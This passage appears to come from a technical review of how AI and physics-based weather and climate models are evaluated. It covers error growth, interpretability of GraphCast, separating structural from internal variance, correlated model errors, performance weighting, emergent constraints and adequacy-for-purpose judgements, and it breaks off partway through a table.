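Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict the weather backwards in time. This should be practically impossible over several days. Friction and mixing smooth out differences in the atmosphere, so running the equations backwards magnifies every small error until the simulation fails. Yet a network trained on ERA5 made skilful predictions 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future.

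The researchers attribute both results to coarse training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They tested this explanation on the Lorenz 96 equations, using 8 slow variables to represent large weather patterns and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks with the same design and training score on different parts of the data, six to predict forwards and six to predict backwards. Networks that saw only the slow variables at long intervals forecast them accurately but had no butterfly effect. When the networks saw every variable at the shortest interval, tiny errors grew rapidly and backward predictions failed, as they should, but forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

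Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. Its developers released separate networks for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour network had no butterfly effect and was skilful for 9.3 days. Tiny errors grew much faster in the one-hour network, and it was skilful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less conclusive than the Lorenz one because the one-hour network takes 24 times as many steps, which gives it more chances to add errors. The one-hour network also produced too much small-scale variation, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that its rapid error growth is the real butterfly effect.

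Their explanation for the trade-off is that a network can learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without simulating the small motions themselves, which avoids the errors those motions would amplify. This improves forecasts, but researchers can't use such a model to estimate how far ahead the real atmosphere is predictable.

### Three kinds of understanding

Evaluators can understand a model in different ways. O'Loughlin and colleagues distinguish three:

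- **Instrumental understanding** is knowing how well a model performs on a test, such as its RMSE.
- **Statistical understanding** is knowing how its outputs depend on its inputs. The fixed carbon dioxide runs provide this for ACE2.
- **Component-level understanding** is knowing which part of the model causes a success or failure.

Physics-based modellers often seek the third kind. In 1995 Peter Gleckler and colleagues investigated why the models in AMIP implied that the ocean carried heat north in parts of the Southern Hemisphere, when it should carry heat towards the South Pole. They suspected the models' clouds, and when they replaced the simulated effect of clouds on radiation with observations, the implied heat flow was in the right direction. More recently, researchers found that the US model CESM2 became unstable when it simulated the last ice age. Going back to an older cloud scheme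 fixed the problem and led the researchers to discover incorrect settings for cloud particles.

O'Loughlin and colleagues acknowledge that this understanding is always partial, because the components of a climate model interact. But developers can use it to identify what to repair and to help them better predict how the model will behave in new conditions.

Most methods for explaining AI models provide only statistical understanding. For example, a researcher may alter parts of a weather map to see which affect the forecast most. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that methods applied after training approximate the relationship between inputs and outputs without exposing the model's internal structure. These methods can also contradict each other. O'Loughlin and colleagues cite a study in which 84% of practitioners interviewed had run into conflicting explanations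 in their daily work.

Developers have sometimes traced a fault to part of a network's design. An early version of FourCastNet became unstable in forecasts longer than about ten days. Its developers suspected that the cause was a mathematical operation that treated the globe as a flat map with its opposite edges joined, which distorts the poles. They replaced it with one designed for a sphere, and the model then ran stably for up to a year. ACE2 uses this newer type of network.

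### Looking inside the network

A fault like ACE2's dependence on carbon dioxide is harder to locate because it is spread across millions of learned values. Interpretability researchers try to find meaningful patterns in these values. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) notes that most earlier work on AI weather models examined how sensitive the models are to their inputs, not how they are organised internally. That began to change when *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), by MacMillan and Ouellette, identified physical features inside GraphCast.

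The main tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the forecasting model's internal numbers as a combination of a few recognisable patterns, called features. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied one to GraphCast in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*. GraphCast stores 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points on the globe and updates them in 16 layers. The autoencoder describes the numbers at each point with 32 features chosen from a dictionary of 4,096.

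Liu and colleagues compared the features with 205 tropical cyclones from 2018 and 2019. They scored the overlap between each feature and the cyclones' area from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The best feature typically scored 0.51 and reached 0.85 for Hurricane Dorian near its peak. In deeper layers, the best feature overlapped more with the cyclone's position six hours later than with its current position, as one would expect if those layers were assembling the forecast.

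Unlike a cloud scheme in a climate model, these features are not fixed parts of GraphCast. Liu and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same layer, and each produced different features, with the best overlap ranging from 0.35 to 0.51. The general organisation did recur, with information about a cyclone spread over several features and some features tracking both its position and its pressure pattern.

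A match between a feature and a storm is only a correlation. Intervening on the feature gives stronger evidence, and MacMillan and Ouellette found that altering a cyclone feature changed GraphCast's forecast. This is a step towards component-level understanding, but these studies have not used a feature to diagnose and repair a forecast error. A convincing test for ACE2 would be to find the features that link land temperature to carbon dioxide, weaken them, and show that the simulated land then responds correctly to a warmer ocean.

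So far, retraining models has explained more about their errors than examining their internals. Clark and colleagues traced a wrong response to the training data by changing the data and keeping the network the same, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues did the same for error growth in Lorenz 96. Gleckler and colleagues used a similar approach when they traced an error to clouds by replacing the clouds' effect. Retraining can show developers what to change, though not where in the network a fault lies.

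### When forecast skill is enough

Some users may not need these physical checks. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether developers should want AI weather models to behave like physics-based ones if that makes the forecasts worse. Physics-based modellers also leave out physics that doesn't help them, and many of their models exclude sound waves, which take a lot of computing to simulate and have almost no effect on the weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that this comparison is limited, because the small motions missing from AI training data do affect the weather.

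The argument is strong for forecasts of large-scale weather up to about ten days ahead, because forecasters can check these against thousands of past cases. A fault that affects the forecasts will soon show up in the scores. WP-MIP's AI models predict temperature well in this range despite their unrealistic smoothing.

A good score is evidence of a model's skill only for the quantities and conditions that evaluators have tested. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues consider competitive results on standard scores necessary but not sufficient for AI and hybrid models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that missing small-scale physics may contribute to poor forecasts of unprecedented storms. They also ask whether it affects forecast probabilities several weeks ahead, which depend on how fast errors grow.

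The argument is weakest when a user changes the forcing. Given observed ocean conditions and carbon dioxide, the original ACE2 can generate many alternative versions of the weather since 1980 with about the right warming over land, although some regional wind trends will be too weak. But if a researcher held carbon dioxide constant and let the ocean warm as observed, the same model would simulate almost no warming over land. In that experiment, physics-based models produce about two thirds of the land warming they simulate with all forcings.

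## Interpreting disagreement between models and combining their results

After running these tests, an evaluator will usually still have several models that give different answers. Before averaging their answers or choosing between them, the evaluator needs to know how much of the disagreement is due to chance, and how much independent evidence the models provide when they agree.

### Separating chance from differences between models

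Suppose three models simulate the same decades. Their average warming trends are 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 K, and each model's runs vary around its average with a standard deviation of 0.1 K. The spread across all the runs has two parts:

total variance = average variance within the models + variance between the models' averages

The first part is internal variability, 0.1² = 0.01 K². The second is structural uncertainty, (0.4² + 0² + 0.4²)/3 = 0.107 K². Structural uncertainty makes up 0.107/0.117, or about 91%, of the total. Extra runs would hardly narrow the range, so the evaluator should investigate why the models differ. If the averages had been 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85 K, the structural share would have been only 14%.

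Landsberg and colleagues add a third part, which they call forced variability, for data that cover many months. It measures how much the average of all the models changes over time. In monthly data it consists mostly of the seasonal cycle.

This method measures only the differences between the participating models. If all of them leave out the same process, the resulting error does not appear in the spread.

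### Why agreement can be weak evidence

If eight newspapers print the same agency story, a reader still has only one source. Models that share code or training data can repeat each other's errors in a similar way. Suppose *N* models have errors of the same typical size σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation ρ. The error of their average then has this variance:

variance = σ² × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*

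For independent models it would be σ²/*N*. Comparing the two gives the number of independent models that would be equally informative:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Eight models with an error correlation (ρ) of 0.5 are equivalent to 8/4.5, or about 1.8, independent models. Adding more models of the same kind barely helps, because a hundred would be equivalent to 1.98 and the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.

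The spread between the models reflects only the errors they do not share, so it does not reveal this problem. In this example, the eight models would typically differ from their average by about 0.71σ. Someone who assumed their errors were independent would divide this by √8 and expect the average to be wrong by 0.25σ, but its typical error is 0.75σ, three times as large.

The formula is a simplification, because some pairs of models are more alike than others. Evaluators also can't measure the correlation between models' errors in a climate that has not occurred, so they have to estimate it from past errors and from what they know about how the models were built.

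### Climate model genealogy and model democracy

Many physics-based climate models are related through shared code. In 2011, David Masson and Reto Knutti grouped models by how similar their output was. Models from the same centre tended to fall close together, as did models from different centres that used versions of the same atmospheric code. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) explain in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence* that few groups have the resources to develop every component themselves, so many borrow components or build them jointly. This avoids duplicated work, but it also means that CMIP can gain models without gaining as many independent ones.

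Even counting the models is difficult. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2026) sorts 51 CMIP6 simulations into 37 models, but still counts CESM2 and CESM2-WACCM separately and includes three models from the French CNRM family.

Despite these relationships, climate scientists have usually given every model one vote, a practice known as model democracy. Knutti and colleagues identify four assumptions behind it and argue that none strictly holds:

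- **The models are reasonably independent.** Many share ideas or large parts of their code.
- **They are equally plausible.** Some reproduce the observed climate much worse than others.
- **They are scattered around the truth.** Shared limitations can push them all in the same direction.
- **Their range represents the real uncertainty.** The range may be too wide if it includes unrealistic models, or too narrow if every model lacks the same process.

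Model democracy, the practice of weighting all models equally, persists mainly because scientists have not agreed on a better alternative. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) notes that equal weights imply that the models simulate future climate change equally well. But it cites a 2010 demonstration that projections can be less reliable with weights that do not reflect the models' real skill than with equal weights.

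### Shared errors in AI models

AI climate models mostly lack this long history of borrowed code. Baxter and colleagues note that they do not share governing equations or parameterizations passed down through generations of models. But every AIMIP model learned from ERA5, and two of the eight are closely related to other entries. Developers also use similar training scores, which can produce similar faults such as excessive smoothing.

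A supplement by Landsberg and colleagues contains clear evidence of a shared error. It lists each model's average error in the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa. The models' individual errors show how much averaging helps:

| Models | Typical error of one model (RMS) | Error of the models' average |
|---|---|---|
| Seven AI models, 2015–2024 | 8.6 m | 8.2 m too low |
| Five physics-based models, 1979–2014 | 23.7 m | 13.0 m too low |

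Averaging cuts the error of the physics-based models by 45% because some of them overestimate and others underestimate. It cuts the error of the AI models by only 4% because all seven underestimate, and they share more than 90% of their mean squared error. If the models' errors in general had a correlation of 0.9, seven models would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

The AI models are still more accurate here, at least when compared with ERA5, although the periods differ. In the training years, their average was only 1.5 metres too low, so their shared error did not come simply from copying ERA5. All seven models were too cold over land in the test decade, which would lower the 500 hPa level because air contracts as it cools. None received greenhouse gases as an input, so AIMIP's rules may have contributed to the shared error.

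Zhang and colleagues looked for shared errors in weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes. They gave each forecast a 1 if it predicted a record and a 0 if it did not, then calculated the correlation between models. All the AI models were positively correlated, and the researchers concluded that they tend to err on the same events, perhaps because of their common training data.

This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because two accurate models would also be correlated, since both would predict a record when one was coming. A more direct test would use only the records that occurred. If two models each miss 40% of these records independently, they should both miss the same record about 16% of the time. A much higher figure would show that they fail together. Some events are hard for any model, so an evaluator should also check whether two AI models miss the same records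 more often than an AI model and a physics-based model do. Language models that learn from similar text may also fail together.

Adding a less accurate model to an average can reduce the error more than adding a more accurate one, if the less accurate model's errors are more independent. Suppose an AI model has a typical error of 1 K. Averaging it with an equally accurate AI model reduces the error to 0.97 K if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging it instead with a physics-based model that has a typical error of 1.1 K reduces the error to 0.91 K if the correlation is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues recommend running AI and physics-based models in parallel, although they base this on the physics-based model's better forecasts of record-breaking events.

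### Two measurements of disagreement

In November 2026, two groups compared the spread of the AIMIP models with that of physics-based models and seemed to reach opposite conclusions. Baxter and colleagues found that AI models disagree much more, while Landsberg and colleagues found that they disagree less. The two groups measured different things:

| | Baxter and colleagues | Landsberg and colleagues |
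|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Trends from 1981 to 2014 | Monthly values from 1979 to 2014, relative to each model's own average |
| AI models | All eight | Five, without cBottle, MD-1.5 and the coarser NeuralGCM |
| Measure | Range containing the middle 90% of all runs | Variance between models, separate from the variance within each model |
| AI spread compared with physics-based spread | 2–6 times as wide for temperature and moisture, 0.8–1.7 times for winds | About a third of the variance for land temperature |

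Baxter and colleagues report that warming over land ranges from −0.28 to 1.18 K across AI models, compared with 0.63 to 1.06 K across physics-based models. One poor model, MD-1.5, widens the AI range, but even without it, the AI models' spread in temperature and moisture trends is 2–5 times as wide as that of the physics-based models.

Landsberg and colleagues calculated a variance between models of 0.73 K² for AI models and 2.18 K² for physics-based models. Correcting for the chance variation in five runs per model leaves about 0.26 K² and 1.61 K², which raises the ratio between the two groups from about 3 to about 6. Internal variability was lower in the AI models, at 2.37 K² compared with 2.84 K². It averaged only 0.91 K² in cBottle and MD-1.5, the two models that use diffusion throughout, and partly for this reason the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

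The results are compatible because trends contribute very little to monthly variance. If models' trends over a period have a standard deviation *s*, then after subtracting each model's average, they contribute this much:

variance due to trends = *s*² / 12

If the distribution is normal, Baxter and colleagues' AI range implies a standard deviation of about 0.44 K, which adds 0.016 K², or about 2% of the 0.73 K² that Landsberg and colleagues measured. The real share is probably larger, because trends at individual places vary more than the average over all land, but it would still be easy to miss.

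Most of the monthly variance comes from the seasons. The AI models learned the same seasonal cycle from ERA5, so they agree on it closely. Training did much less to make them agree on the long-term trend, which is tiny in any one time step. Landsberg and colleagues found that the gap between AI and physics-based models narrows for 12-month averages, as we would expect from this explanation.

#### Comparing the spread with ERA5

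An ensemble's spread can be too wide, so Landsberg and colleagues also checked both groups of models against ERA5. At each place, they pooled the values from all the models and months, then calculated the fraction that lay below each ERA5 value. If the pooled distribution is right, these fractions are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and have a variance of 1/12. A higher variance means ERA5 values fall too often near the edges of the distribution, so the ensemble is too narrow.

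For monthly temperature, the AI ensemble's spread was too narrow, while the physics-based ensemble's was too wide by a larger margin. The threshold for the hottest 1% of months is more than 1 K higher in the physics-based ensemble than in the AI models, and the researchers attribute 86% of that difference to forced variability, mainly the seasonal cycle. The physics-based ensemble may therefore exaggerate at least some of its hotter extremes.

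The physics-based models did better on 12-month temperature averages. Their distribution differed from the ideal about a thirteenth as much as the AI models' did. Someone planning for several unusually warm years in a row should therefore not rely on the AI models' better monthly result.

#### When the ocean is warmer

In AIMIP's simulations with the ocean 2 K warmer, the variance among the five AI models roughly doubled, from 0.73 to 1.42 K². After the correction for chance, it more than tripled, from 0.26 to about 0.90 K². ERA5 contains no climate this warm, so the models' shared training no longer keeps their results similar. But the size of the increase depends on which models the researchers include. When they left out one model at a time and resampled the months, the result ranged from 0.78 to 1.70 K². ACE2.1's own runs also diverged, and its internal variability nearly doubled.

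Landsberg and colleagues did not include physics-based simulations with a warmer ocean, so their results don't show whether AI models or physics-based models would disagree more among themselves in that climate. The results show only that the AI models' close agreement in today's climate is a poor guide to their agreement in a warmer one.

The spread between models can understate uncertainty when used alone. The AI models differed from one another on wind trends about as much as the physics-based models did, yet nearly all the models made the summer wave pattern over Europe too weak. An evaluator who treated the models' range as the full uncertainty would have excluded what actually happened.

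Baxter and colleagues caution that the spread of AI models can't be compared directly with that of physics-based models, because it partly reflects random differences in training and different ways of generating runs. ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen share much of their network, but their warming trends high above the tropics differ by more than the full range across physics-based models. Much of this difference disappears after allowing for the sudden jumps in their simulations. A developer could measure how much spread comes from random differences in training by training the same network several times and comparing the trends.

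### Weighting by performance and independence

Instead of model democracy, Knutti and colleagues proposed giving less weight to inaccurate models and to near-duplicates. Their method uses each model *i*'s distance *D*<sub>i</sub> from observations and its distance *S*<sub>ij</sub> from every other model *j*. Both distances are typical differences across selected quantities, such as temperature and sea ice.

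The performance part should be largest for a perfect match and fall towards zero for a model that does not resemble the Earth:

performance = exp(−*D*<sub>i</sub>²/σ<sub>D</sub>²)

The independence part counts how many times the ensemble contains a similar model. Each model counts as 1 for itself, and every other model adds between 0 (completely different) and 1 (identical):

repetition = 1 + sum over the other models of exp(−*S*<sub>ij</sub>²/σ<sub>S</sub>²)

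A model's weight is its performance divided by its repetition, scaled so that all the weights add up to 1.

Suppose models A and B are identical, C is completely different, and all three are equally accurate, so they have the same performance value, *p*. A and B each have a repetition of 2, while C has a repetition of 1. Dividing performance by repetition gives weights of *p*/2, *p*/2 and *p*. Dividing these by their total, 2*p*, gives ¼, ¼ and ½. A and B together get the same weight as C, so submitting a copy of a model does not change the combined result. Several runs of the same model split its weight in much the same way.

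The two constants determine how strict the method is. A model at distance σ<sub>D</sub> has 37% of the performance value of a perfect one, and a model at twice that distance has 2%. A very large σ<sub>D</sub> returns the method to model democracy, while a very small one gives nearly all the weight to a few models.

Knutti and colleagues chose σ<sub>D</sub> with a perfect-model test. They treated each model in turn as the real world, weighted the others by how well they matched its past, and checked whether the weighted range contained its future. A 90% range should contain it about 90% of the time. This gave a minimum σ<sub>D</sub> of 0.37. Related models make the test too easy because they can predict each other well. With only one model from each institution, the minimum rose to 0.57, which would make the final ranges about 20% wider.

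They applied the method to September Arctic sea ice, where equal weights are hard to defend because some models have almost no ice today and others have more ice in 2100 than satellites observe now. The weights depended on the amount of ice, its recent trend, and the average and variability of temperature. In a scenario with moderate emissions, the weighted models projected nearly ice-free Septembers by 2100, with a range from zero to about 4 million square kilometres. The unweighted range was too wide to support a conclusion.

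Critics of weighting object that a model that matches the past well may not predict the future well. Knutti and colleagues accept that the link is often unclear, and say that equal weights may then be the safest choice. They argue that weights based on irrelevant measures are in effect random, and that random weights do little harm if there are many models. With few models, random weights can make the result much worse. Knutti and colleagues also recommend always showing the unweighted result alongside the weighted one, and choosing new weights for each question.

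### Emergent constraints

Scientists can sometimes use disagreement between models to learn about the future. An emergent constraint is a relationship, found across many models, between something people can observe now and a future change they cannot observe yet. Scientists fit a line through the models and then insert the real observation:

future change = *a* + *b* × observable quantity

For example, suppose the line is 1 + 2*x*, the observed *x* is 1.5 with an uncertainty of 0.1, and models typically lie 0.3 K from the line. The estimate is 4.0 K, with an uncertainty of √(0.3² + (2 × 0.1)²), or 0.36 K.

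Alex Hall and Xin Qu published a well-known example in 2006. As snow melts, darker ground absorbs more sunlight, which causes further warming. Models that simulate a strong effect each spring also simulate a strong one under climate change. Scientists can measure the real effect every spring, without waiting for the future climate. Arctic sea ice is another example. Models that simulate faster ice loss in recent decades tend to simulate faster loss later, plausibly because of the same feedback between ice and sunlight.

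A physical reason for a correlation is important because researchers can test thousands of observable quantities and find some that correlate with future warming by chance. Among 20 independent models, an unrelated quantity will have a correlation stronger than 0.44 with future warming about 5% of the time, so testing 1,000 such quantities would produce about 50 correlations this strong. Shared code makes strong chance correlations more common. If it makes the 20 models equivalent to only six independent ones, the 5% threshold rises to 0.81.

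A relationship that holds across models can also fail to hold in the real world. Knutti and colleagues warn that a structural fault shared by the models can make an emergent constraint look stronger than it is. The observation may be misleading too. Natural variability probably contributed to the recent rapid loss of Arctic ice, so a projection based only on that trend could exaggerate future loss.

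### CMIP6 models that warm too much

Model democracy became harder to defend with CMIP6 because some of its models overestimated recent warming. According to the essay *How to judge a model beauty contest?*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had previously averaged all the models equally. In its latest assessment, it gave less weight to the ones that warmed too fast.

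Many later studies continued to average all the models, so some scientists suggested the simpler rule of leaving out any model whose transient climate response falls outside the IPCC's likely range of 1.4–2.2°C. The transient climate response is the warming at the time carbon dioxide doubles after a gradual rise. Jiang and colleagues describe two other options, which are to adjust the models' weights gradually or to compare the models at the same amount of warming, such as 2°C, whenever each one reaches it. The last option doesn't address how fast the world will warm, so it can't be used to project conditions in a particular year.

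The essay accepts the 1.4–2.2°C rule as a temporary fix but objects to making it permanent. A model could warm too much in one hemisphere and too little in the other and still pass. Modellers might also tune their models to pass, so that an error in the clouds cancels another error, and the two may no longer cancel in a warmer climate. Once a separate estimate determines global warming, the models only add regional detail. The essay suggests minimum standards on several measures instead, so that modellers have less reason to tune for one number.

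Jiang and colleagues tried to avoid relying on the IPCC's expert judgement by weighting 37 models according to global temperatures from 2016 to 2024. They fitted a line between cumulative carbon dioxide emissions and warming in each model, then measured how far the observations fell from that line:

weight ∝ (mean squared error)<sup>−9/2</sup>

The exponent comes from the nine years of data. It makes the weights very sensitive to error, since a model with an error 10% larger than another's gets only 42% as much weight. Seven models received almost no weight.

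A method that gives less weight to models that warm too much can still project more warming than the IPCC does. One such method estimates 0.58°C of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with the IPCC's 0.45°C. Its median projection for 2100 is 2.67°C of warming, compared with 2.39°C when the IPCC's estimate is used.

There are several reasons to treat this result cautiously. Natural variability can have a large effect over a period as short as nine years. The scenarios also include other greenhouse gases and airborne particles, but the line was fitted as if carbon dioxide caused all the warming, so the estimate may be too high. One of the five most heavily weighted models comes from the Max Planck Institute, where developers had tuned their model to match historical warming. The method also counts related models separately without reducing their weight.

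The comparison of uncertainty also needs correcting. Jiang and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.37–0.79°C for their estimate and describe 0.27–0.63°C as the IPCC's 90% range. But they also give the IPCC estimate a standard deviation of 0.18°C, so 0.27–0.63°C contains only about two thirds of the probability. The matching 90% range would be about 0.15–0.75°C.

### Keeping the models separate

The economist Charles Manski rejects the assumption that scientists have to combine models into one projection. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that a common reason for averaging is partly a matter of algebra. For any set of models:

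average squared error of the models = squared error of their average + variance between them

The squared error of the average is therefore never larger than the mean squared error of the individual models. If two models are wrong by 1 K and 3 K in the same direction, their average is wrong by 2 K. Its squared error is 4, which is lower than the models' mean of 5 but higher than the better model's 1. Averaging counts as an improvement here even though both models are biased the same way. The size of the improvement is still informative, as the difference between 4% and 45% for the 500 hPa level shows.

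Manski recommends keeping every credible model and choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the extra cost of a decision compared with the best one for the world that turns out to be real. Suppose a town is choosing a sea wall, and two models imply these total costs, including flood damage, in millions:

| Choice | Cost if model A is right | Cost if model B is right | Largest regret |
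|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| High wall | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The town would build the high wall. It can make this choice without deciding how likely each model is to be right, which is useful when nobody has a sound basis for weighting them. But one badly wrong model can determine the choice, so someone still has to decide which models are credible. Related models are less of a problem here than in an average, since adding a copy of model A would not change the table.

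### Whether these methods work for AI models

Forecasters can already weight AI weather models, because they can check each model's skill against new outcomes every day. Jiang and colleagues note that researchers applied the kind of weighting used in their paper to weather forecasts in 2005, before applying it to climate models. The main precautions are to calculate the weights from forecasts made after training ended and to account for correlated errors.

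Neither performance weights nor emergent constraints are ready for AI climate projections. Knutti and colleagues' method measures a model's distance from observations, but for an AI model trained on ERA5, a small distance may only mean that the model fits its training data. cBottle would have received a high weight for its pre-2014 stratospheric winds, which it had memorized. Evaluators could use the test decade instead, but ten years is too short to measure many of the relevant quantities.

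The independence part of the method may treat two accurate models as duplicates, because their output is similar even if their developers worked separately. Knutti and colleagues did not consider this serious for physics-based models, which are usually much further from the observations than duplicates are from each other. AI models trained on ERA5, however, are often close to it and therefore to one another. Evaluators could instead compare how these models respond to a warmer ocean, or compare their errors against observations that did not go into ERA5.

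Emergent constraints need more independent models than AIMIP has. Its eight entries come from six groups, and with six models a correlation as high as 0.8 could be due to chance. The existing results also give little reason to expect a simple link between past and future. A constraint based on past land warming would have favoured cBottle, which simulated cooler land when the ocean became warmer, over DLESyM, which simulated warmer land.

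Researchers could test whether weighting works by training several AI designs on one physics-based model's simulation of the present climate. They would weight the designs by their performance in that climate, then check whether the weighted average predicted that model's simulated future climate better than an unweighted average did. Repeating the test with other physics-based models would show whether the result depended on which one was used. Until such a test succeeds, it is safer to publish each AI model's projection separately, alongside physics-based ones, and to leave out models that fail basic physical checks.

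## Deciding which uses a model can be trusted for

A model usually does well on some of these tests and poorly on others. ACE2, for example, produces realistic maps of average rainfall but attributes most of the warming over land to carbon dioxide. A single overall grade would hide this difference from users. In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) argues that evaluators should instead ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose.

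### Adequacy for purpose

In 1994 Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that nobody can verify a computer model of nature, and that a match with observations gives it only partial support. Parker goes further. Scientists know from the outset that a model is false in some respects, because it simplifies, so it makes little sense to ask whether observations confirm "the model". The question also encourages people to trust results that nobody has tested. Parker's alternative is a narrower claim:

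*A model is adequate for a purpose if people who use it in a stated way, in stated circumstances, are very likely to achieve that purpose.*

Her example is a model of storm surge. Its purpose is to predict whether the sea will exceed hazardous levels at particular places within 48 hours. The users are forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, who follow their usual procedure in a climate like today's. A different user, procedure or climate could change whether the model can be trusted for that purpose.

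Whether a model can be trusted for a particular use can depend on how its output is processed. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, Pangu-Weather predicted the track of Typhoon Saola in 2023 fairly realistically for the first few days but had trouble with the storm's strength. A small statistical model that corrects Pangu-Weather's output recovered much of the missing skill. Pangu-Weather may therefore be adequate for predicting a typhoon's winds only with the correction.

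In Parker's view, evidence counts only if it bears on the stated use, and a low average error may not bear on it. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) tested an AI ocean model on a simulation of the climate 6,000 years ago. Further training that reduced the model's mean squared error did not always improve its results in that climate. A large error may also be harmless if another part of the procedure corrects it. Climate scientists already judge models according to their use. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* notes that they excluded or gave less weight to some CMIP6 models when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

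Parker also distinguishes direct tests from indirect ones. A direct test checks the model on a sample of its actual uses, such as last month's forecasts. Nobody can directly test a model of how radioactive material would spread from a particular reactor without an accident there. Evaluators can test it indirectly, on other materials in other places, but success over flat ground is weak evidence if the reactor is surrounded by hills.

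### Objections

Purposes are often vague. "Projecting the climate of a world 2 K warmer" could mean 2 K warmer than today or than before industrialisation, and it could refer to global averages or to floods on one river. Parker accepts this difficulty and makes clarifying the purpose an early step of the evaluation, since nobody can test for success without knowing what would count as success.

A more serious objection is that many models fit the past equally well but project different futures. *Systematic benchmarking of climate models* (Hassler, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which modellers tuned one climate model in several ways. The resulting global climates looked equally plausible, but the model's climate sensitivity varied by more than 0.5 K. The philosopher Joel Katzav therefore proposed asking only whether a model's results are "real possibilities", roughly,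 outcomes that nobody has good reason to rule out.

Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one than accurate prediction. If a model isn't adequate even for that, the problem is a lack of knowledge, not a fault in her approach. Revealing possibilities can still be useful, as when a town chooses its sea wall by minimising the largest regret and so needs a list of credible outcomes rather than a single prediction.

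Even tests on past data can be hard to interpret. An adequate model may have small errors everywhere, or large errors that cancel. Evaluators therefore don't know how closely a model should match each observation unless they have a hypothesis about why it works. Experiments like the one that held carbon dioxide constant in ACE2 are valuable because they test such a hypothesis.

Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose may not be a good basis for evaluation when the people who generate data are separate from those who use it. Wallis is writing about processed datasets, but public archives of simulations create a similar separation. For example, a flood planner might download AIMIP output from developers who never considered floods.

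### The cost of being wrong

How reliable a model needs to be depends on what happens if it fails. Philosophers use the term inductive risk for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Here that means trusting an inadequate model or rejecting an adequate one.

Manski criticises the standard statistical test for ignoring the cost of each mistake. Researchers conventionally allow a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the starting hypothesis and a 10–20% chance of wrongly keeping it, whatever harm would follow. Someone who can estimate the probability that a model is adequate could minimise the expected cost instead, by trusting the model if:

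probability of adequacy > cost of wrongly trusting / (cost of wrongly trusting + cost of wrongly rejecting)

If the two mistakes are equally costly, the threshold is 50%. If wrongly trusting the model costs 19 times as much, it is 95%.

Often nobody has a sound basis for that probability. Manski works on partial identification, which calculates the range of answers that the data leave open. One of his formulas deals with surveys in which some people did not respond. The same algebra applies to a model that evaluators have tested in only some of the conditions in which people will use it:

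lowest possible success rate = share of conditions tested × success rate in tests

highest possible success rate = lowest possible rate + share of conditions untested

If the tests cover 98% of the conditions and the model succeeds in 95% of those tested, its overall success rate is between 93.1% and 95.1%. For a climate that has not occurred, none of the conditions have been tested directly, so the range is 0 to 100%.

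Narrowing that range requires assumptions, such as that a model's errors will stay the same size as the world warms. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" is that stronger assumptions make conclusions more precise but less credible. The physical checks described earlier help show which assumptions are reasonable.

### From metrics to pass marks

Hassler and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which compares simulations with observations, from benchmarking, which often also judges the simulations against standards set in advance. Many common scores don't show whether a model meets such a standard. For example, the PCMDI Metrics Package compares each model's error with the median error across models, so about half the models will look better than the median even if none is fit for use.

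A model's suitability depends on the region, the variables and the question, so the review describes how users choose their own thresholds rather than setting universal ones. In 2020, sea ice researchers selected a "plausible subset" of CMIP6 models based on how much Arctic ice each model lost per degree of warming and on standard measures of sea ice. Water planners in the Colorado River Basin used benchmarking results to screen and weight models.

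To turn a metric into a pass-or-fail test, a user has to decide how large an error the purpose can tolerate, then allow for uncertainty in the measurement. Suppose the limit is 1 K, and a model's measured error is 0.7 K with an uncertainty of 0.4 K either way. The true error could be from 0.3 to 1.1 K. A lenient rule would fail the model only if the whole range were above 1 K, so the model would pass. A strict rule would require the whole range to be below 1 K, so the model would fail. The right rule depends on how harmful it would be to accept an unsuitable model compared with rejecting a suitable one.

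Disagreement between observational datasets also limits how strict a pass mark can be. For north–south winds about 1.5 kilometres up, Hassler and colleagues found that some models matched the reference dataset better than a second observational dataset did. A pass mark tighter than the difference between the two datasets would mainly test whether a model resembles one of them.

CMIP's organisers are building a Rapid Evaluation Framework to calculate many of these measures automatically as groups publish their CMIP7 simulations. It will use only monthly averages, so people concerned with daily extremes will still need their own tests.

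### One decision for three uses

The table applies this approach to three possible uses of AI models. The failure criteria are illustrative, and a real user would attach numbers to them.

| Use | Tests that matter | What would count as failure | Present verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-day temperature forecasts | CRPS and spread–skill ratio on forecasts made after training ended, checked against weather stations | A worse CRPS than the best physics-based ensemble, or a badly overconfident ensemble | The best probabilistic models are adequate, with continued monitoring |
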